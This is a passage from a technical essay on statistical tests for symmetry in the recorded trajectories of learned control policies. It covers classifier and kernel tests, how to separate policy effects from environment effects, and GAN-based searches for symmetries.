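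More flexible networks reduce this risk. Lawrence and colleagues explain that such networks can pick up subtler differences but also overfit more easily, memorising accidents of the training data. In their own experiments, network size made little difference. *Extreme classification* proves that a single classifier, fixed in advance, beats chance on average for every pair of different distributions, even with one training example from each. But no classifier's advantage over chance can exceed half the total variation distance, so if the distributions are nearly identical, the advantage may be too small to detect with any realistic test set.

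Accuracy can also hide a rare but decisive difference. Suppose 1% of the copies show the ball outside the walls and the rest look just like originals. The best possible accuracy is then 50.5%, which a test on 20,000 trajectories would fail to distinguish from chance more often than not. Yet a single ball outside the walls shows that the copies differ from the originals, and an analyst would expect to find one in every hundred copies. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) attributes this problem to the cutoff. A classifier normally chooses the label with a probability above one half, and this cutoff can be far from the best for detecting a difference. In one of the paper's examples, the smallest distance a test can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the sample size, if the analyst adapts the cutoff, but only in proportion to 1/√N if the cutoff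 stays at one half.

### The same percentage for different transformations

D'Alonzo and Russell compare the recordings with one transformed copy at a time. Lawrence and colleagues apply transformations drawn at random from a group to half of the data, so they compare a dataset with the average of all its transformed versions.

This changes the scale. Suppose a scene can appear in r orientations, and the data contain m of them equally often. The copies are spread evenly over all r. The best classifier calls every orientation that occurs in the data an original, so its only errors are the copies that land in one of those m orientations. These make up a fraction m/r of the copies, and the copies are half of the data, so the accuracy is

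1 − m/(2r).

The classifier's accuracy is 50% if all orientations occur (m = r). If only one occurs, the accuracy reaches its ceiling of 1 − 1/(2|G|), where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. The ceiling is 75% for a single reflection, whose group has two members, and 93.75% for the eight symmetries of a square. For an infinite group, such as all rotations, the ceiling is 100%.

An arm that swept counterclockwise in every run would therefore score 100% in a reflection test like D'Alonzo and Russell's, and 75% in one like Lawrence and colleagues'. The choice of a single transformation matters too. Imagine a drone with four possible headings. These are the best accuracies for different habits:

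| Headings, each equally often | Quarter turn counterclockwise | Half turn | Random choice of the four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| north only | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| north and south | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| north and east | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| all four | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The half turn does not register the north–south habit at all. The random choice registers both two-heading habits but cannot tell them apart.

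Accuracies on different transformations also have different causes. For Policy 1, D'Alonzo and Russell's discriminators scored 96% on trajectories shifted at random along one axis and 55% on trajectories reflected in one of the axes. The higher score isn't evidence of a stronger habit, because shifting a run can carry the ball and the arm through a wall, which is easy to recognise whatever the policy does. The reflection leaves the pen unchanged, so it isolates a small preference of the arm. A perfect score can be the least informative. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested generated images against real photographs, their classifiers were nearly 100% accurate for good and bad generators alike, because all the generated ones contained faint checkerboard patterns. The test could rank the generators only after they switched to features that a network had learned from natural images.

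Lawrence and colleagues found strong asymmetries in other widely used benchmarks besides the handwritten digits, on which the classifier scored 86.9%. The classifier recognised rotated molecules with 89.7% accuracy in QM7b, a set of 7,211 small molecules, and rotated objects with 93.9% accuracy in ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 three-dimensional models. For the molecules of QM9, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9% when it received only small neighbourhoods of atoms, so the preferred orientation is more a property of the whole molecule than of its parts.

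These percentages did not predict whether the asymmetry mattered. A common way to teach a network a symmetry is to add randomly transformed copies to its training data. On ModelNet40 this reduced object recognition accuracy from 78.1% to 62.0%, because the objects' standard orientation helps to identify them. On QM7b it nearly halved the error in predicting the molecules' dipole moments, even though the test molecules kept their original, preferred orientations. Lawrence and colleagues therefore also measured how well an item's orientation alone predicts its label. Orientation was clearly useful for ModelNet40 and nearly useless for the properties they checked in QM9.

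### The pusher's thirty results

D'Alonzo and Russell tested ten transformations on recordings of each of the pusher's three policies. The results that most need a second look are those for rotations that don't fit a square pen:

| Candidate transformation | Random policy | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° rotation | 59% | 79% | 68% |
| 60° rotation | 59% | 77% | 67% |
| 120° rotation | 60% | 78% | 64% |
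| Rotation by a random angle | 51% | 64% | 58% |

For the random policy, the classifier's accuracy was 51% for rotation by a random angle and 60% for rotation by 120°. These can't both be close to the best possible accuracy, even though 51% on its own looks like a symmetry. As Tombs and Lester observe, a distribution that is symmetric under all rotations is also symmetric under each of them. Exact symmetry under random rotation would therefore imply exact symmetry under 120°, but the 60% accuracy indicates that this symmetry is broken.

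Let P be the distribution of the recordings, P° its average over all angles, and gP the version of P turned by 120°. Turning P° changes nothing, because it contains every angle equally, so P and gP are equally far from P° in total variation. By the triangle inequality, P and gP are then at most twice as far apart as P and P°. An accuracy of 60% means that P and gP are at least 0.20 apart, so P and P° are at least 0.10 apart. The best classifier for random rotation would therefore score at least 55%, compared with the discriminator's 51%.

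This assumes that each run received its own random angle and that the 60% is not a fluke. The same argument applied to the 45° results gives minimum scores of 64.5% for Policy 1 and 59% for Policy 2. The measured 64% and 58% are slightly lower, which rounding and noise could explain. The random policy's discriminator scored 51%, four points below its minimum. Its task may have been harder because each copy was rotated by a different angle, leaving no single tilt to detect. D'Alonzo and Russell correctly list random rotation as a broken symmetry in this case, but 51% is weak support for it.

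The accuracies for 60° and 120° give a rough indication of the measurement error in the table. The 90° rotation scored 50% for every policy. If it is an exact symmetry, rotating by 120° has the same effect as rotating by 30°, and rotating by 60° has the same effect as rotating by 30° in the opposite direction. These two are equally far from the original distribution, so the best possible accuracies for 60° and 120° must be identical. The measured accuracies differ by one point for the random policy, one for Policy 1 and three for Policy 2. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the table may therefore come from the training of the discriminators rather than from the pusher.

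Unequal sample sizes also weaken the comparison between the trained policies. Only Policy 1, which prefers counterclockwise sweeps, failed the reflection tests, but D'Alonzo and Russell recorded 32,000 trajectories of Policy 1 and 10,000 of Policy 2. They don't report how many they held out. If it was a fifth, the test sets contained 6,400 and 2,000 runs. Each run supplies two test items, itself and its mirrored copy, and a classifier that goes by the arm's direction gets both right or both wrong, so it is safer to count runs than items. With those numbers of runs, the tests would have a 94% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 52% for Policy 1, but only a 56% chance for Policy 2.

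Policy 2 could thus have a weaker version of the same habit. A habit as strong as Policy 1's would almost certainly have shown up in 2,000 test runs if the discriminator was equally good. That is doubtful, because it had less than a third as much training data. The analyst could easily check this by drawing 10,000 of Policy 1's trajectories at random and repeating the test. If accuracy on the reflections is still about 55%, the difference comes from the policies.

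Running thirty tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If all thirty transformations were true symmetries and the tests were independent, a 5% significance level would produce at least one false alarm 79% of the time. The usual correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 2,000 test runs, this raises the accuracy threshold from 51.8% to 53.3%, and the chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55% falls from 99.8% to about 94%. The choice of threshold matters for borderline results like the 51%, but hardly affects most of the pusher's results, which are either far from 50% or very close to it.

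The analyst can also run fewer tests. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023) note in *Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* that for a small group it may be enough to test a few members that generate the rest. A quarter turn and one reflection generate all eight symmetries of the square, so the pusher's half turn and second reflection add no new hypothesis. Policy 1's scores of 55% and 56% are not separate evidence of two broken symmetries, because each reflection is the other followed by a half turn.

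### Better tests and what they cost

The easiest way to improve a reported accuracy is to add a confidence interval. An accuracy of 50% has a 95% interval of about 43% to 57% with 200 independent test trajectories, 47.8% to 52.2% with 2,000 and 49.3% to 50.7% with 20,000. The interval shows how much asymmetry the test could have missed, but only for the discriminator that the analyst trained. A better one might score above the interval's upper end.

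A positive control shows whether the discriminator can detect a difference of a given kind and size. The 120° rotation is a rather easy control for the pusher because it moves the walls. A control closer to the suspected habit would start with 5,000 recorded counterclockwise runs and 5,000 clockwise runs, then discard 909 of the clockwise ones. The remaining dataset is 55% counterclockwise, so the reflection test should score about 55%. If it scores 50%, then a 50% score for Policy 2 means little. Lawrence and colleagues ran a graded control on handwritten digits by rotating a growing fraction of them, and the classifier stayed close to the theoretical optimum throughout. However, a control shows sensitivity only to the asymmetry that the analyst thought of.

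Negative controls, where no asymmetry should appear, guard against detecting one that doesn't exist. *Using unsupervised learning to detect broken symmetries* (2021) trained networks on images of particle collisions, some with a built-in difference between left and right and some without. The networks detected the difference where it existed but not in the controls.

Training several kinds of discriminator makes it less likely that all of them miss the same asymmetry. But if the analyst reports the best of ten test scores, luck alone will push it above 50%. The safe procedure is to hold out part of the training data, use it to choose one discriminator, and evaluate only that one on the test set. This takes extra computation and leaves less data for training.

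The analyst can also get more from each discriminator by using its probabilities, since accuracy treats a run labelled with 51% confidence like one labelled with 99% confidence. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, average the logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives to the correct label over one of the samples. In simulations with 100 variables and 100 examples per class, this test had more power than the accuracy test with the same type of classifier. However, to estimate what would happen by chance, they shuffle the labels and retrain the classifier 200 times, which would mean 6,000 training runs for the pusher's thirty tests. Using accuracy does not always lose much power. Ramdas (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied a simple linear classifier on two bell-shaped distributions with different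 means and found that the accuracy test's power improves with more data at the best possible rate, though perhaps with a constant-factor disadvantage.

Bansal and colleagues rely on ranks instead. For each held-out copy, their test draws a fresh set of originals and finds where the copy's score ranks among theirs. If copies and originals have the same distribution, every rank is equally likely, however bad the classifier is, so the false-alarm rate stays under control. The test then checks whether the ranks are evenly spread. In their two-cloud example, moving the vertical line two standard deviations too far to the right lowers the accuracy from 59.9% to 51.4% but doesn't change the order of the points. A random point from the right-hand cloud still scores higher than one from the left-hand cloud 64% of the time, so the rank test loses no power. The test can't help when the line is turned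 by 90°, because the ranks then contain no information either. Drawing fresh originals for every copy takes a lot of data, so Bansal and colleagues also offer a version that uses no more data than the ordinary test.

Kernel tests don't need a trained classifier. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two items, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy use it to compare recorded runs with randomly transformed copies. Their p-values are exact, even for small samples, because if the data are symmetric, every position within a given orbit is equally likely. The test therefore brings each run to a standard orientation, transforms it by a new random member of the group, and calculates the same statistic for the resulting artificial dataset. It repeats this many times and bases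 the p-value on how the real statistic ranks among the artificial ones.

A kernel test can use all the data, because it needs no training set. But the kernel has to measure the similarity of whole trajectories, which may differ in length and mix positions, angles and velocities. A poorly chosen kernel can hide a difference, just as a poor classifier can. Lawrence and colleagues used a classifier because they lacked a suitable kernel for materials data that include chemical information. The number of similarity calculations also grows with the square of the sample size, so comparing 10,000 runs with 10,000 copies takes about 400 million, before any repetitions.

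None of these tests can establish symmetry, because symmetry is their null hypothesis. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that two distributions differ by at least a chosen margin, so rejecting it is evidence that they differ by less. Equivalence tests come from drug research, where a manufacturer must show that a cheaper drug works like the established one. They also avoid rejecting a symmetry just because it is slightly imperfect, as ordinary tests do when the sample is large enough.

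An analyst could apply this idea to a discriminator by trying to show that its true accuracy is below 52%. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, an 80% chance of success requires about 3,900 independent test trajectories, or about 15,500 if the margin is 51%. The conclusion would apply only to that discriminator, whereas Liu and Gandy's tests set the margin on a kernel distance between the distributions. Their first test uses a normal approximation and is powerful, but it can declare equivalence too often when the margin is small. The second estimates the threshold by resampling the data, which controls this error better but gives lower power. The analyst still has to choose the margin in both tests. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest difference that the test could detect with a given power, but a different margin may matter to an operator who has to stand beside the arm.

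All of this concerns the distribution of whole trajectories, which also depends on where the runs start. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy also have a test for the distribution of one variable given another. Testing the distribution of the action given the state checks whether the policy is equivariant, even if the distribution of states is not symmetric. They show that equivariance is equivalent to a form of independence. If each action is turned by the rotation that brings its state to the standard orientation, then for an equivariant policy the result may depend on the state's orbit but, given the orbit, is independent of the state's original orientation. These tests are difficult with many variables, although the symmetry often reduces the number that matter. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024) develops further versions and applies them to particle collisions at the Large Hadron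 Collider.

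## Separating the policy's symmetries from the environment's

When a discriminator beats chance, the recordings are asymmetric, but its accuracy doesn't identify the source of the asymmetry. D'Alonzo and Russell attribute Policy 1's failed reflection tests to the policy, and the drone's failed vertical reflection test to gravity. To justify such attributions, an analyst has to separate three influences on every recording: where the runs start, how the policy acts, and how the environment responds.

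### Three factors in every trajectory

The probability of a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is a product of these influences,

p(τ) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) ⋯,

where ρ is the distribution of start states. Now apply a transformation g to every state and action. If the start states are symmetric, ρ(gs₀) equals ρ(s₀). An equivariant policy leaves every π factor unchanged, and symmetric dynamics leave every p factor unchanged, so p(gτ) = p(τ) and the trajectories are symmetric. For continuous states the argument also needs g to preserve volume, which rotations, reflections and shifts all do.

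Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) prove a step-by-step version in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. If the distribution of states is symmetric at one step, an equivariant policy and symmetric dynamics keep it symmetric at the next, so a symmetric starting distribution stays symmetric throughout. Their policies receive a "skill", an input that selects one of many learned behaviours. The result holds only if g transforms the skill along with the state and the distribution of skills is also symmetric. The pusher's target must meet the same two conditions.

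An asymmetric recording therefore proves that at least one of the three factors is asymmetric. Whether symmetric recordings imply a symmetric policy depends on what the log contains. If it contains complete states and all actions, they imply that the policy is symmetric in the situations that the runs visit, because a symmetric joint distribution of two variables gives an equivariant distribution of one variable given the other (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy).

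But D'Alonzo and Russell gave their discriminators no motor commands. For the drone they also left out its orientation, on the grounds that position and velocity capture the motion well enough. Without actions, the recordings contain only the combined effect of policy and environment,

T(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a),

and a lopsided policy can cancel lopsided dynamics in this sum.

Control engineers have the same difficulty. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which data from normal operation cannot separate the controller's gain from the gain of the process it controls, so a weak controller on a responsive process can look the same as a strong controller on a sluggish one. In robot learning, *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) compares learners that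 receive an expert's states and actions with those that receive only the states. It proves that the gap between them comes from disagreement between expert and learner about which action produced a given change of state.

### A lopsided drone with symmetric tracks

Imagine a drone that moves along an east–west line and tries to hover at the origin. Its position x is in metres, positive to the east. Each second the policy commands a movement of a metres, and a steady wind, which the log omits, pushes the drone another metre east:

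x′ = x + a + 1.

The even-handed policy commands a = −x/2, which is equivariant under the east–west mirror. The lopsided policy commands a = −x/2 − 1, so at every position it steers one metre further west. The starts are symmetric, with half of the runs beginning 8 metres east of the origin and half 8 metres west.

| Time | Lopsided, from the east | Lopsided, from the west | Even-handed, from the east | Even-handed, from the west |
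|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| 1 s | 4 | −4 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 s | 2 | −2 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 s | 1 | −1 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

The lopsided policy's tracks are exact mirror images, so a discriminator trained on positions cannot beat 50%. The even-handed policy's tracks all drift towards a point 2 metres east of the origin and their mirrored copies towards a point 2 metres west, so a discriminator can separate them perfectly. The trajectory test gives the wrong answer about both policies. The bias would appear only on a calm day, when the lopsided policy would settle 2 metres west of the origin.

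Logging the commands solves this problem. The lopsided policy commands −5 at 8 metres east and +3 at 8 metres west, where an equivariant policy would command +5. The even-handed policy commands −4 and +4 at the same positions.

Even then, the analyst needs to know what the policy receives as input. Suppose the drone measures the wind w and commands a = −x/2 − w. If w is always 1, the log looks the same as the lopsided policy's. Yet this policy is equivariant, because the mirror reverses the wind as well as the position. The analyst needs runs in different winds to distinguish a fixed bias from a correction for the wind. D'Alonzo and Russell avoid this problem by varying the wind at random, recording its direction and transforming it with the flight, but an unrecorded asymmetry in the aircraft itself could still cause the same confusion.

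### Random actions as a baseline

D'Alonzo and Russell's way of separating the factors is to record a policy that acts at random, and to treat the result as a test of the physics alone. If a transformation passes under the random policy and fails under the trained one, they conclude that training broke the symmetry. There are four possible outcomes:

| Random policy | Trained policy | Possible explanations |
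|---|---|---|
| near 50% | near 50% | everything is symmetric, or the trained policy cancels an asymmetry that random actions don't reveal |
| near 50% | above 50% | a lopsided policy, asymmetric targets, or physics that the random runs never encountered |
| above 50% | above 50% | asymmetric surroundings, with a policy of either kind |
| above 50% | near 50% | a policy that compensates for its surroundings, or a weaker discriminator |

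Policy 1's reflections belong in the second row. D'Alonzo and Russell choose the first explanation there, a lopsided policy, which is reasonable because they had seen the arm's counterclockwise tendency. In general, the baseline can't rule out the other two explanations.

One reason is that random and trained policies visit different states. An arm that twitches at random near its starting position may never reach a place where a cable drags on it. An equivariant trained policy that makes wide sweeps will reach it, and its recordings will be asymmetric although the policy is not. D'Alonzo and Russell's results contain a version of this effect. They suggest that their discriminators detected the 120° rotation more easily under the trained policies than under the random policy, in the same pen, because the trained pushers bounce the ball off the walls.

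The random runs also have no target. The trained policy's discriminator therefore receives target positions that the baseline's does not, so any asymmetry in where the targets appear will look like an effect of training.

Finally, the random policy is equivariant if its noise favours no direction, which is normally the aim. This makes a failed baseline easy to interpret, but it can hide an asymmetry in the dynamics. Suppose there is no wind, but a fault reverses the drone's steering whenever it is west of the origin. Random commands point east and west equally often, so reversing them doesn't change the distribution of tracks, and the baseline scores 50%. Under the equivariant policy a = −x/2, the drone returns to the origin if it starts in the east but flies further and further away if it starts in the west. The policy's recordings fail the test, and an analyst who trusts the baseline will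 blame the policy for a fault in the controls.

A second trained policy makes a better baseline. Policies 1 and 2 have the same goal in the same sort of pen, so if their start states and targets come from the same distributions, any real difference between their recordings must come from the policies. Such a difference doesn't prove that either policy is asymmetric, since two equivariant policies can differ in how often they reach an asymmetric part of the environment.

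### The drone's unexplained 94%

The weaknesses of the baseline matter most for a result that D'Alonzo and Russell don't discuss. When they shifted the drone's flights up or down by random amounts, the discriminator's accuracy was 53% for the random policy and 94% for the trained one. Yet they write that the trained policy shows the same symmetries as the random one, with similar accuracies. This is true for the other eight transformations in the table, where the accuracies differ by at most five percentage points.

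Even the 53% is unlikely to be luck. If D'Alonzo and Russell held out a fifth of their 164,000 random flights, it is about 11 standard errors above chance. The amount of data cannot explain the gap either, because the trained policy's discriminator scored far higher with only 10,000 flights.

A probability distribution can be invariant under all rotations, but Chiu and Bloem-Reddy point out that none can be invariant under a group like the group of all shifts. Invariance would make every 10-metre band of height equally likely, and the probabilities of infinitely many equally likely bands can't add up to 1. A score near 50% therefore shows only that the shifts were small compared with the spread of the flights, or that the discriminator missed the difference. If start heights are spread evenly over a range and the analyst moves each flight up or down by 5% of that range, the start heights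 alone allow an accuracy of 52.5%. A flight policy can still be equivariant under shifts, giving the same commands at every height, even though the distribution of its flights can't be invariant.

The simplest explanation of the 94% is that the trained flights cover a narrower set of heights. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a later simulation from the same project, with three targets at a height of 100 metres and three at 150. If the earlier targets also stood at a few fixed heights, nearly every shifted copy would put its targets at heights where no original target stood. The discriminator could then recognise copies from the targets alone, whatever the policy did. However, the earlier simulation placed two targets at random in each run, and D'Alonzo and Russell don't say how the heights were chosen.

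The policy could also have good reason to respond to height. In the later simulation, the reward penalises reaching the ground, so a competent drone should fly differently at 5 metres than at 150. This would be a real departure from shift equivariance, and the correct behaviour for the task. The drone's policy in that simulation is a planner. It uses a learned model of the flight dynamics to predict the results of many candidate action sequences, then carries out the first action of the best one. A dependence on height could come from the reward, the learned model or the planner.

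The ground is a less likely cause. If the random flights had often ended on the ground, their shifted copies would have ended in mid-air or below the ground, and the discriminator should have scored far more than 53%. A misprint is also possible. To decide between these explanations, D'Alonzo and Russell could train one discriminator on the targets' heights alone and another on flights in which every height is measured from the starting point. If the first scores about 94%, the result is not evidence about how the drone flies.

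### A controller that learned from its starting positions

Start states can also shape the policy itself during training. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) give an early example in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They studied a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It earned a reward of 200 in their test. They approximated it with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. To build the tree, they sampled new states similar to the recorded ones, ran the controller on each, and repeatedly chose the question that best separated "left" from "right".

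We would expect from the physics that the action does not depend on where the cart is on the track, and that mirroring the state reverses the action. The tree had neither property. Bastani and colleagues attribute both failures to the simulation's start states. The cart always started from a similar position, so its position was closely correlated with its velocity and the controller could use either one to choose its action. The pole usually fell to the left first, so the controller specialised in stopping that fall. They warn that the controller may do badly if the starting position or the direction of the first fall changes.

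This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the controller from balanced starts. The tree is also only an approximation, and could be lopsided where the controller is not. To guard against this in their user study, which included two questions about symmetry, they checked the tree's answers against the controller, and all of them matched. Position may also matter because, in the standard version of the task, a run ends when the cart goes too far along the track, so a good controller should take some account of position near the ends.

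Balancing the starts when testing would help to expose such a bias, since any remaining asymmetry could no longer come from the starts, but it would not remove the bias. Balanced starts in training don't guarantee an equivariant policy either. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) shows a robot whose unconstrained policy learned a gait with different left and right steps and failed to turn symmetrically, although the problem was symmetric. The paper attributes such behaviour to insufficient exploration of some possible movements.

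### Testing one factor at a time

The dynamics can be tested without the policy if the log contains actions. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021), in *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, use single transitions (s, a, s′) rather than whole runs. They collect 1,000 transitions with random actions and fit a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how densely the data fill each region of transition space. They set a density cutoff that 90% of the recorded transitions exceed, transform every transition, and compute the share of transformed copies that still exceed it. If that share is above a second threshold, ν, they accept the transformation as a symmetry of the dynamics. This test would correctly reject the mirror for the drone in the unrecorded wind, because every mirrored transition contains a westward push that never occurs in the log.

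Choosing ν is difficult. These are the average shares over five repetitions for the pole-balancing task, CartPole, and for Acrobot, in which a motor has to swing up two linked poles that hang from a pivot:

| Task | Transformation | True symmetry? | Share above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | mirror the state and the action | yes | 0.80 |
| CartPole | shift the cart along the track | yes | 0.25 |
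| Acrobot | mirror the angles, velocities and torque | yes | 0.86 |
| Acrobot | reverse the torque only | no | 0.35 |

A threshold of 0.30 would accept the false symmetry in Acrobot, while the true shift symmetry in CartPole needs a threshold below 0.20. No threshold gets both right, because the false symmetry has the higher share. Angelotti and colleagues explain that a transformation which changes only a few of the recorded numbers produces copies that stay close to the original data, and reversing the torque changes only one. The CartPole shift probably fails because its copies lie where the random policy seldom went. The test estimates the density of whole transitions, so even a copy that obeys the physics perfectly scores badly there. The share also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The method assumes deterministic dynamics and doesn't check the reward.

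*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* has a newer test that also shows where the symmetry fails. It trains two networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, one unconstrained and one required to be equivariant. Both can be accurate where the dynamics are symmetric, but elsewhere the equivariant network can only learn an average over the transformed versions, so the predictions differ. For the windy drone, the unconstrained network would learn x + a + 1 and the equivariant one x + a, a difference of one metre everywhere. A cable that drags only at the far left would cause a difference only there. The method labels the largest differences as broken symmetry, so it can also mislabel states where one network is badly trained.

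An analyst can test the policy's symmetries by applying Chiu and Bloem-Reddy's test to the action given the state, and the environment's by applying the same kind of test to the next state given the state and action. General-purpose tests of conditional independence have poor statistical properties, so *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* holds part of the data fixed and generates artificial samples that satisfy the symmetry. Unlike tests of whole trajectories, conditional tests also work for shifts. For the drone's height, an analyst would check whether the commands change when the drone and its targets all move up together.

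### Choosing the data and the comparison

An analyst who wants to make a claim about the policy can proceed in this order:

1. Check that the start states are symmetric, including targets, wind and payload. If they are not, balance them or use only the conditional tests in step 2.
2. If the log contains the actions and everything the policy received, test the action given that input. Use one randomly chosen step per run, because these tests assume independent samples and neighbouring steps are not independent. A failure is evidence of a lopsided policy whatever the environment is like. A pass applies only to the kinds of situations in the log.
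3. If the log has no actions but a simulator is available, start random-action runs from states that the trained policy passed through, with the targets in place, and record the actions. Test the dynamics on these transitions. If they are symmetric and so are the starts, a trained policy that fails the trajectory test is lopsided. If it passes, it is probably equivariant where it has been, provided that different commands have different effects.
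4. If the dynamics are asymmetric, or nobody can test them, trajectories without actions support no claim about the policy, whether the accuracy is 50% or 100%.

An analyst who can run the network can skip most of this by giving it a state and its mirror image and comparing the two actions.

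## Searching for symmetries nobody has listed

Comparing a policy's actions in a scene and its mirror image is simple, but someone has to think of the mirror first. The classifier test is also limited to the transformations the analyst lists. Suppose the pusher's pen stands at 20° to the coordinate axes. Reflecting the recordings in either axis then tilts the walls, so both reflections fail the test, even if the policy treats the two halves of the pen exactly alike. The reflections that would pass are about lines tilted by 20°, and no list can include every line, angle and centre. A search instead starts with a family of transformations described by a few adjustable numbers, and changes those numbers until the transformed recordings look like the originals.

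Tombs and Lester test only symmetries that someone has proposed for a scientific reason, rather than searching for new ones. They count any transformation that leaves a distribution unchanged as a symmetry, so nearly every distribution has a great many. A fair die, for example, has 720, one for each way of relabelling its faces. Any search has to deal with this abundance, since most of the symmetries it could find are of no interest.

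### A generator against a discriminator

*Symmetry GAN* (Desai, Nachman and Thaler, 2021) introduces SymmetryGAN, a method for finding symmetries in physics data. It adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network turns random numbers into artificial data and a discriminator network learns to tell the artificial data from real data. SymmetryGAN's generator is a function g with adjustable parameters that takes a real data point x, instead of random numbers, and returns a transformed copy g(x). The discriminator's output d(x) estimates the probability that its input x is an original rather than a transformed copy.

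Both train on a single loss, summed over the N recorded data points:

L = −(1/N) Σ [log d(x) + log(1 − d(g(x)))].

The loss is small if the discriminator gives originals a probability near 1 and copies a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower the loss and the generator to raise it.

Let p be the density of the originals and q the density of the copies. For a fixed g and unlimited data, the best discriminator is

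d*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

the share of originals among all the data at x. Where originals are three times as common as copies, it equals 3/4. Substituting d* into the loss gives L = 2 log 2 − 2 JS(p, q), where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only for identical distributions. The generator can therefore raise the loss only by making the copies more like the originals. The loss peaks at 2 log 2, about 1.386, where p = q. At that point d* is 1/2 everywhere, so the discriminator can only guess.

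Desai and colleagues first tried this on 128 samples from a bell curve with mean 0.5, using a generator of the form g(x) = b + cx. Only two maps of this form preserve the curve, the identity g(x) = x and the reflection g(x) = 1 − x. Training found only these two, reaching the identity when the slope c started positive and the reflection when it started negative. At c = 0, the generator sends every data point to the same place, which makes its output easy to tell apart from the real data. The loss drops sharply there, so gradual adjustments cannot move c from one sign to the other.

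A search can also get stuck at a map that is not a symmetry. When Desai and colleagues fixed b at 1, a search that started with a positive slope ended at 1 + 0.5x. This was the best map it could reach, but its loss is below 2 log 2, which shows that it is not a symmetry. They recommend training a new classifier on the final map, which amounts to running the fixed-list test with that map as the candidate.

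### The flip that every distribution has

Even a loss of exactly 2 log 2 can be misleading. Let F(x) be the share of the data below x. The map

g(x) = F⁻¹(1 − F(x))

sends each value to the one at the mirrored rank, so the 10th percentile goes to the 90th and the 90th to the 10th. It leaves the distribution unchanged, and applying it twice restores every value, so it looks like a mirror symmetry. Every continuous one-dimensional distribution has such a flip, however lopsided it is.

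Suppose a log contains the waiting times between an arm's pushes, and that they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second. The density is e⁻ˣ, and F(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ. The flip is then

g(x) = −ln(1 − e⁻ˣ).

For waits with density p(x) = e⁻ˣ, the map g(x) = −ln(1 − e⁻ˣ) sends a wait of 0.1 seconds to 2.35 seconds and a wait of 3 seconds to 0.05, and leaves the median, 0.69, unchanged. A map preserves a density if p(x) = p(g(x)) |g′(x)|, where the slope g′ accounts for stretching. Here p(g(x)) = 1 − e⁻ˣ and |g′(x)| = e⁻ˣ / (1 − e⁻ˣ), so their product is e⁻ˣ, which is p(x). No discriminator can therefore tell mapped waits from the originals with better than 50% accuracy, even though the map only exchanges short waits for long ones.

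Desai and colleagues object that physicists expect one symmetry to apply to many systems, whereas this flip has to be rebuilt for each distribution. The flip above, applied to exponential waits with a mean of half a second, moves the median from 0.35 seconds to 1.23. They therefore add a reference distribution, which they call inertial by analogy with the inertial frames of mechanics, and count a map as a symmetry only if it preserves both the data distribution and the reference.

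The reference is the uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal lengths, areas or volumes. A transformation that preserves it must preserve length in one dimension, area in two and volume in three. In one dimension, the slope must be 1 or −1 everywhere, so only shifts and flips of the form b − x qualify. The exponential flip doesn't, because its slope is about −9.5 at 0.1 seconds and −0.05 at 3 seconds. The only qualifying transformation that preserves an exponential distribution is the shift by zero.

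To ensure that maps preserve the reference distribution, an analyst could train a second discriminator on samples from it or discard unsuitable maps after the search. Neither method works when the reference is uniform over an unbounded space, because no one can sample from it. Desai and colleagues instead restrict the generator to volume-preserving maps from the start.

The same problem exists in higher dimensions. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) notes that for any smooth density there are smooth maps that mix the coordinates but leave the distribution unchanged. The uniform reference does not exclude all of these maps. For example, rotating each point in a round cloud about the centre, by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, preserves both the cloud's distribution and areas.

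Even some linear maps are unwanted. For example, the map (x, y) → (y/√2, −√2 x) preserves areas and also preserves a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 along x and 2 along y. Desai and colleagues' search found this map among its symmetries. If x and y were a ball's coordinates in the pen, the map would distort the pen's walls. An analyst who wants only rotations, shifts and reflections has to limit the search to them.

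### Doing nothing, and one map at a time

Volume-preserving maps that bend space are hard to describe with a fixed set of parameters, even in two dimensions. Desai and colleagues therefore search only among linear maps with a shift, g(x) = Mx + V, where the matrix M has determinant 1 or −1. These include rotations, reflections, shears and reorderings of the coordinates. For the pusher's 14 numbers, the family would have 209 adjustable parameters.

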